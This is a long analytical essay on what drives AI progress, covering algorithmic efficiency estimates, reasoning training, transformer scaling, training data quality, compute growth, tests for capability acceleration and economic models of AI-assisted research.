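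Much of the necessary data is also secret. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the model out. Figures for compute used after pre-training are even rarer, which is why so many entries in the table are marked "mostly pre-training", even though developers have put much of their recent effort into reasoning. The numbers largely leave out improvements in methods used after pre-training.

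Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger existing one, makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual estimates of training compute count only the small model's run, which makes this a gain of more than thirtyfold, but they leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

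This is why catching up and pushing the frontier forward can happen at different rates. A company trying to match last year's best model can learn from that model's answers and knows the goal is achievable, advantages that a company building the first model of a new kind doesn't have. The fixed-capability method measures catching up. It is the right way to estimate how soon a rival or a hobbyist could reproduce today's systems, but it may overstate how much the leading company gains from better methods.

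But distillation doesn't seem to explain the high figures. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate and still got 6. When they included those models and the Qwen 2.5 family, the estimate was about 5. The test is imperfect because companies often don't say which models they distilled, and even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Companies may also have become better at benchmarks specifically. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing the same models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements and on benchmarks that they don't. Scores on the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a little over a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that tuning specifically for the reported benchmarks explains only a small part of the gain. The comparison can't rule out that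 companies have improved at benchmark-like tasks in general.

### What reasoning training was worth

Reasoning training is the clearest recent case of a change in method with a large effect. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Berg estimated its compute-equivalent gain by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. They fitted an S-shaped curve from pre-training compute to benchmark score for a series of GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1's score. The gain is that amount divided by GPT-4o's actual compute.

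The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond and around tenfold on two sets of mathematics problems. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were based on, so very little of the gain came from the extra compute.

The hypothetical model in this comparison might be impossible to build, because there may not be enough text for such a large pre-training run. The curve also attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, so the calculation may understate how much reasoning contributed.

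A bigger problem is that o1 thinks for longer before it answers, and a compute-equivalent gain in training leaves out the compute used to run the model. Ho and Berg used Anthropic's models to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and they assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The total gain was again around tenfold, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100. The training itself would account for a roughly threefold gain, which was present without extended thinking, and the longer thinking for another threefold. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one, and extended thinking multiplied the length by a further 10 to 20.

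The gain also depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch tracks. They showed little advantage at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on those tasks.

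A single tenfold gain equals about a year of software progress at the newsletter's rate, or two years at the older rate of threefold a year. This one arrived within months, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have predicted it from any pre-training curve. Other techniques applied after pre-training have usually produced gains of 5 to 30 times on the tasks they help with, according to one set of rough calculations cited in the 2026 newsletter. There is no good estimate of how fast such gains accumulate. Anthropic has published a figure of threefold a year but did not explain its reasoning.

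### Gains that grow with compute

Ho himself found the high estimates hard to reconcile with the changes engineers had made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use its compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account experimentally for the 2024 paper's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team, mostly at MIT, started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with each replacement.

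| Modern component | Older component | Saving in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block | Rescaling them after | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 times |

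The savings also don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the modern components reverted together. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an actual Model T because the parts don't fit together, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. All the changes they tested came to less than tenfold, and they estimated from other papers that the changes they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. The total is therefore less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

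The team found the rest by comparing LSTMs with transformers at different scales. The LSTM, the standard language model before transformers, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To reach a loss of 4.4, which takes a transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much.

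So there is no single answer to how much the transformer was worth. If removable loss falls as compute to the power α under the old method and to the power β under the new one, the compute-equivalent gain at compute F is proportional to

F^(β/α − 1).

A new method's advantage is the same at every level of compute if its exponent equals the old method's, and grows with compute if its exponent is steeper. The two measurements above imply that the transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power of about 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.6 times as large. If that trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds a factor of 10,000.

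The other change that depends on scale is the switch from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's recipe makes models too large, and the compute this wastes eventually grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues derived this mathematically but did not test it. They estimated a gain of nearly tenfold from the switch for the largest training runs they considered.

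Their full account, extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, gives a 21,400-fold gain over an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla recipe for a factor of nearly 10. Together they make up 91 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale because the factors multiply. For 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. That total is within about a factor of three of the 2024 paper's estimate.

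A developer can therefore appear to make software progress without inventing anything. If a company builds the same kind of transformer every year and only raises its compute, the model's efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't change relative to the previous year's transformer. Much of the software progress reported since 2012 consists of such gains over an older architecture, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that steady growth in compute, rather than a steady flow of discoveries, may account for most of the progress.

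This argument depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the headline figures extend the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. A small error in either exponent would change the total greatly. LSTMs are also hard to tune. When the team turned off dropout, a setting useful mainly with small datasets, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger scales might close part of the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Earlier researchers have disagreed about whether architecture affects the exponent, although a study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs.

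The switch to the transformer explains little of the recent gains. Ho and colleagues estimated their sixfold yearly fall from models released in 2023 or later, and practically all of those are transformers, so a 2025 model can't have beaten a 2024 one by switching from the LSTM. Gundlach's result may well account for most of the historical 22,000-fold gain, but it can explain the recent gains only if the benefits of newer changes also grow with scale. Some might. Ho points out that the improvements to reinforcement learning tested by Khatri's team changed how steeply performance rose with compute.

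### The case for better data

Better training data is the main rival explanation, which Beren Millidge argues for in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compared Qwen3, a model family Alibaba released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 is far better, and he thinks no realistic amount of extra compute would close the gap if Llama 2's data stayed the same.

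Llama 2 was trained on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included a great deal of synthetic text (text written by other models), much of it mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 probably has more knowledge of subjects that aren't tested, such as internet spam and obscure old forum posts.

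He also points to spending on human-written training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. The money pays for doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and for replicas of websites where models can practise. Millidge concluded, somewhat pessimistically, that if developers have to buy examples of every skill, their models still lack whatever lets people learn efficiently. He argued that covering all human knowledge this way would be slow and very expensive.

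Millidge admits that his evidence amounts to "vibes", and he proposed a better test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, does this for pre-training. The team picked one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest is UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness.

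Since a model's loss depends on the text it is measured on, the team scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed to match the old performance by a factor of 12, and the newest model design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The post describes this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but factors that multiply are easier to compare as logarithms, and on that basis data supplied about two thirds of the total. The two gains also overlap. Multiplied together they would make a 44-fold gain, but changing both at once improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Data contributed more whichever change is counted first, but the margin depends on the order. The new recipe seems to add only another 1.25-fold after the new data, while the data adds about fourfold after the new recipe.

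The result may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one can absorb mediocre text along with the good. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to read the same pages dozens of times. Design improvements may also matter more at scale than these tests can show, since many of them exist to stop large training runs from failing.

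Whether data is better also depends on the test. In these experiments, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English prose, so the patents probably didn't improve the scores.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which the best web collection was ten times as efficient, according to its creators, and most common collections were within a factor of three of one another. These figures suggest that public web data has improved roughly tenfold in total, not tenfold a year. Commercial data with synthetic text and expert answers may have improved much faster, but neither study tested that kind of data.

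The two explanations conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach's team measured loss on a fixed type of text, so it could not measure the benefit of training on different text. The data experiment missed the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer because it began in 2019, after that switch. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe plausibly explain most of the progress up to about 2022. Data and reasoning training fit the evidence better for the years since. In his 2026 review, Ho also gives weight to both data and scale, but he isn't sure that either is consistent with the numbers.

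### Whether better methods pay off without more compute

These explanations imply different outcomes if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), but this assumes that a new method gives the same benefit at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the historical gain came from running larger models with existing methods, and that part would end if compute stopped growing. Gains from data probably depend less on scale, but they are also limited, because most public datasets are drawn from the same web crawl and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much by filtering it.

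*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats capability as the joint product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They warn that a shortage of training compute could hold capability back even while methods improve. They also note that progress in methods has historically depended on continued growth in compute, which a lack of power or capital might restrict.

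However, their paper also reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This gain didn't require a larger model, because the target stayed at GPT-2's level. It is also far larger than the changes on Gundlach's list would explain. The Chinchilla recipe, the modern components and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, together multiply efficiency by a few tens at most. Some of the 700-fold gain may come from software that keeps chips busier, which saves time but not FLOP. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with the view that methods barely improve at a fixed scale.

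Recent experience at the frontier is consistent with this. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter says capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason. Outsiders can't tell how long that could last, because the companies hold the relevant records. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency within laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the field, and think companies could feasibly publish it.

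## Growth in compute set against growth in capability

The measured pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024, but compute growth did not speed up. Some observers have concluded, partly correctly, that capability depends less on compute than people believed. But they usually compare capability with the compute used to train released models, and developers use most of their chips for other things.

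### How fast each kind of compute has grown

All the estimates in this table come from Epoch AI.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 4 times | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | estimate of late 2026 |
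| World stock of AI computing power | about 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |

The growth rate in the first row has the longest record, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, but there is little evidence about 2026. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute grew about 4.3 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If it had then grown fivefold a year, the largest run by November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

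A run of that size is physically possible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of its chips' rated speed, it would supply about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has trained a model on that scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models is sparse after early 2025.

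Chip supply has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Since a dollar buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, buyers have to spend about 1.7 times as much each year to sustain 2.5-fold growth. That matches the roughly 70 per cent annual growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies.

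The laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they have taken a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Epoch AI estimated these figures mainly from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If chips start work about three months after their sale, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at that time. The five laboratories would have used 38 per cent of them, and OpenAI alone 11 per cent. These shares are rough, because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide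 their chips between frontier AI and services such as advertising.

Spending figures give a more recent picture of growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending is an imprecise measure of computing power. Better chips provide more computing power per dollar, but the price of renting chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

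A larger total amount of compute does not necessarily mean a larger training run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than to inference or training released models, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show that capability can grow without a matching growth in training compute. Each full GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous one. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. The scores below are from Epoch AI.

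| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | about 10 times GPT-4's, in pre-training |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | probably less than GPT-4.5's |

GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its compute would suggest. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow measured how benchmark scores rose with compute across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found GPT-4.5 on that trend or slightly above it. On Ho and colleagues' slope, ten times the compute adds roughly 9 points on the current ECI scale, which is close to GPT-4.5's 11-point gain over GPT-4. Many people nevertheless took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding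 than a smaller one from Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which is everything that comes after it, including reinforcement learning. More pre-training still helped, but with the reasoning methods of late 2024, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training and cost far less. In the article's example, a model takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pre-training.

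OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes more time and compute to run through its practice tasks, and training it well would have required more experiments and more high-quality data. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

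By Ho and colleagues' slope, getting from GPT-4.5's score to GPT-5's through compute alone would have taken about 25 times as much compute. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so part of the improvement came from inference.

Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, Epoch AI considers it likely that the model took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a larger model supplied some of the training material, as in distillation, the size of the final run also depends partly on whether that model's compute is counted.

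### How fast capability has grown

Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, when the growth of the best score rose by 90 per cent, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A later version of the analysis instead separates reasoning models from those without reasoning. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best models without reasoning by 6.

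These are two ways of describing much the same data. The break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so if those models caused the change, the estimated date is too early. Only a handful of models set records each year, so an error of a few months is unsurprising. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, because it depends on the slope before the break, and scores for models from before 2023 are much less reliable.

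The faster pace has continued. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 166 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 16 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, or about 15 points a year. Among publicly scored models, growth in the index appears to have sped up once and then held steady, with no clear sign of further acceleration. The gains vary by subject. Astra holds the record on the index's mathematics version, but on the software-engineering version it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

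METR's time horizons show a similar change, but the size of the change depends on the period chosen. METR (2026) gives these doubling times on its current set of tasks, and the last column converts them to yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

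Part of the apparent speed comes from METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026. On the older tasks, time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The revision made the trend steeper because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent.

By early 2026, the best models had become too good for METR to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, about twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest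 ones.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate rose from 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the horizon at 80 per cent rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. In February 2026, people could have cited the first measure as evidence of an acceleration or the second as evidence of a plateau.

METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it does not test some models. When Metavert read METR's data in October 2026, the last logged update was from May. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that progress sped up between 2023 and 2025, but nearly useless for telling whether it sped up again in 2026.

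### Testing for an acceleration

It is easy to see a bend in a noisy chart, so a sounder test is whether a bent line would have predicted later models better than a straight one. That is the approach of Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which uses four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon.
- An index built from several mathematics benchmarks.
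- An index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, which for the capabilities index meant models up to June 2024, and checked its predictions against later models. Then they added one more observation and repeated the fit and the check. The main score was the typical error over the next six months. Because this score uses only later data, a flexible curve does not score better just for fitting the earlier points closely.

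More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two turned the records into daily values. They also left out observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The broad result was the same each time.

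The capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described the trends best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models tested on it get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change. This one exception is weak evidence that progress in general stayed steady. It is still a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the three measures that sped up, because they consist largely of programming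 and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning.

The study is a limited guide to the future. Its best fit, a pair of straight lines, depends on separating reasoning models from others, which nobody could have done in early 2024. Several curves that keep accelerating fitted almost as well, and they imply very different futures. So there is good evidence that the pace rose, but much weaker evidence about whether it is still rising. The cause is also hard to isolate, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more inference and taught models to write out their reasoning within the same few months.

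### Does capability depend less on compute?

Training compute grew fivefold a year, and each tenfold increase coincided with a gain of about 11 points on the index before April 2024 and about 21 points afterwards. If compute were the only cause of progress and each tenfold increase always added the same number of points, a 90 per cent faster pace would have required training compute to grow about 21-fold a year. All the growth rates in the first table are much lower. Even OpenAI's total compute took two years to grow 17-fold.

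Faster overall growth in compute therefore can't explain the acceleration. A forecaster who treated total training compute as a complete guide to progress in 2023 was wrong, as the GPT-5 case also shows. But it doesn't follow that progress would continue at nearly the same pace if compute grew much more slowly.

Progress outran expectations partly because reinforcement-learning compute grew much faster than total training compute. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months. If each tripling of it is as useful as a tripling of pre-training compute, the gain would match that from 100 times as much pre-training compute, although total training compute would only double. Progress in this example depends heavily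 on compute, but on a part whose rapid growth is hard to see in the total.

Language models had also gone through a phase in which their training compute grew faster than that of AI systems as a whole, which could last only while they were small by comparison. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of notable language models had grown about 9.5-fold a year since 2017. Growth in the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year around the middle of 2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

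This account implies that progress should have slowed once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Grok 4 had apparently reached that point by July 2025, yet the capabilities index kept rising by about 15 points a year until at least September 2026. Other companies may have reached that point later, or better methods and data may have kept progress going. Training runs may also have started to grow again, as Epoch AI predicted in its article on GPT-5. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic charges about five times as much for Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026. This may mean that the model is about five times as large, though a company can raise its prices for other reasons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic's more recent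 progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, but didn't attribute the increase to faster growth in compute.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Epoch AI's scores for many reasoning models come from settings that allow long reasoning, such as GPT-5 on "high" or Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking. Some of the apparent gain in capability from the same training compute therefore comes from extra compute that users pay for each time they run the model. Hardware has made long reasoning easier to provide. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

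Because experiments also use compute, they affect what would happen if compute stopped growing. OpenAI could train a better model with a smaller final run partly because it had already used a lot of compute on experiments to find out how. Comparing only the two models' final runs would credit the whole gain to better methods, even though some of it depended on that experiment compute. Experiments don't obviously explain why progress sped up, though, because there is no sign that the compute available for them suddenly grew faster.

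Finally, the acceleration may be smaller than the measures suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing METR's trend with data OpenAI published on its own internal work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data cover only four months at one company, and real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides difficulty. But if Naam is right, some of the gap between growth in compute and growth in capability comes from the choice of tasks.

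The evidence indicates that developers found more efficient ways to turn compute into capability, so a model's quality no longer depends simply on the size of its training run. But their total compute was also growing about fourfold a year, so we can't tell how much progress they would have made without that growth.

### Reading the trend forward

Laboratories can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grows. Epoch AI's article on frontier laboratories gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the world to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch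 AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

No such limit applied in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow during the year. Existing data centres may also have room for larger training runs. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while most leading models up to September 2025 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

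If training compute eventually slowed from growing 5 times a year to 2.5 times, the rate at which chip sales are growing, its logarithm would rise 43 per cent more slowly. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that compute directly supplies about half of progress, so the overall pace would fall by about a fifth if methods kept improving as before. If progress in methods slows in proportion to that logarithm's growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the overall pace would fall by the full 43 per cent.

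## What researchers, experiments and AI assistance add

How much a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress depends on what it takes to find better methods. Researchers come up with ideas and write code, then use compute to run experiments that show which ideas work. AI systems now do part of the researchers' work. If they can fully replace researchers, a company can add as many AI researchers as its chips can run, and progress could speed up even if training compute grows no faster. But if progress is limited by the number of experiments a company can run, most of the added researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

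### A formula for research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. With L for research labour, the model is often written as

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

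If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of improvements. If β is above 0, doubling A less than doubles the yearly improvement. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

This version leaves out experiment compute. The usual way to add it is the constant-elasticity form:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ),

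where R is research output, E is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour. L and E are both 1 today, so R is 1 as well. The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable at a fixed rate. Near 0 the formula turns into L^a × E^(1 − a), so each doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage. As ρ becomes very negative, R approaches the smaller of L and E, and extra labour achieves nothing unless compute grows with it.

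When ρ = −1 and the weights are equal, research behaves as if each result took one week, half of it people's work and half of it waiting for experiments to run. With ten times the labour, the people's work takes a twentieth of a week, but the wait is still half a week. A result now takes 0.55 weeks, so the company gets 1.8 times as many. Adding still more labour could at most double the original output, because it doesn't shorten the wait.

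For any ρ below 0, the ceiling is (1 − a)^(1/ρ) as long as experiment compute stays fixed. The table uses equal weights.

| Labour | Output, ρ = 0 | Output, ρ = −0.2 | Output, ρ = −0.5 | Output, ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 | 2 |

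The values in the top row are nearly the same, so a company that doubled its research staff and measured the result perfectly would still struggle to tell a ceiling of 2 from no ceiling. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far an acceleration could go, and settling it would require data from much larger changes than companies have made so far.

### Does compute impose a low ceiling?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 against a low ceiling. Economists mostly estimate ρ from ordinary businesses, where the ratio of workers to machines varies modestly, so applying such an estimate to a thousandfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. Doing so also counts AI researchers only as more workers, not as better ones. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run, or test an idea on a smaller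 model. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments, so E does not really stay fixed.

Davidson also points out that methods have kept improving even though frontier training runs have grown so fast that laboratories can't run many more experiments near full size than they used to. Epoch AI's growth rates are consistent with this limit on experiments, since the largest training runs have grown faster than OpenAI's total computing capacity.

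In a thought experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and the forecaster Eli Lifland considered a company with the same compute as a leading laboratory but fewer and weaker researchers, who have far less time. Most people expect such a company to make much slower progress. If labour matters that much below today's level, it would be an odd coincidence if it stopped mattering just above that level.

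The formula weakens this argument. With ρ = −1, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output to less than a fifth, while raising labour tenfold less than doubles it. The coincidence would also not be odd, since companies choose how to divide their money between staff and chips and have no reason to keep hiring long after extra people stop helping.

The strongest argument that experiment compute is a bottleneck is that small tests can't replace large ones if a new method's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading laboratories to try to estimate how well labour and compute substitute for each other. The two looked like good substitutes when the researchers counted all experiment compute alike, but like strong complements when they assumed that experiments must grow along with frontier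 models. Cunningham and colleagues accept that experiment compute could be a bottleneck, and add that human labour could be one too if AI agents lack the judgement for some parts of research.

### How much more work researchers get done

The labour input is hard to measure, even inside one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

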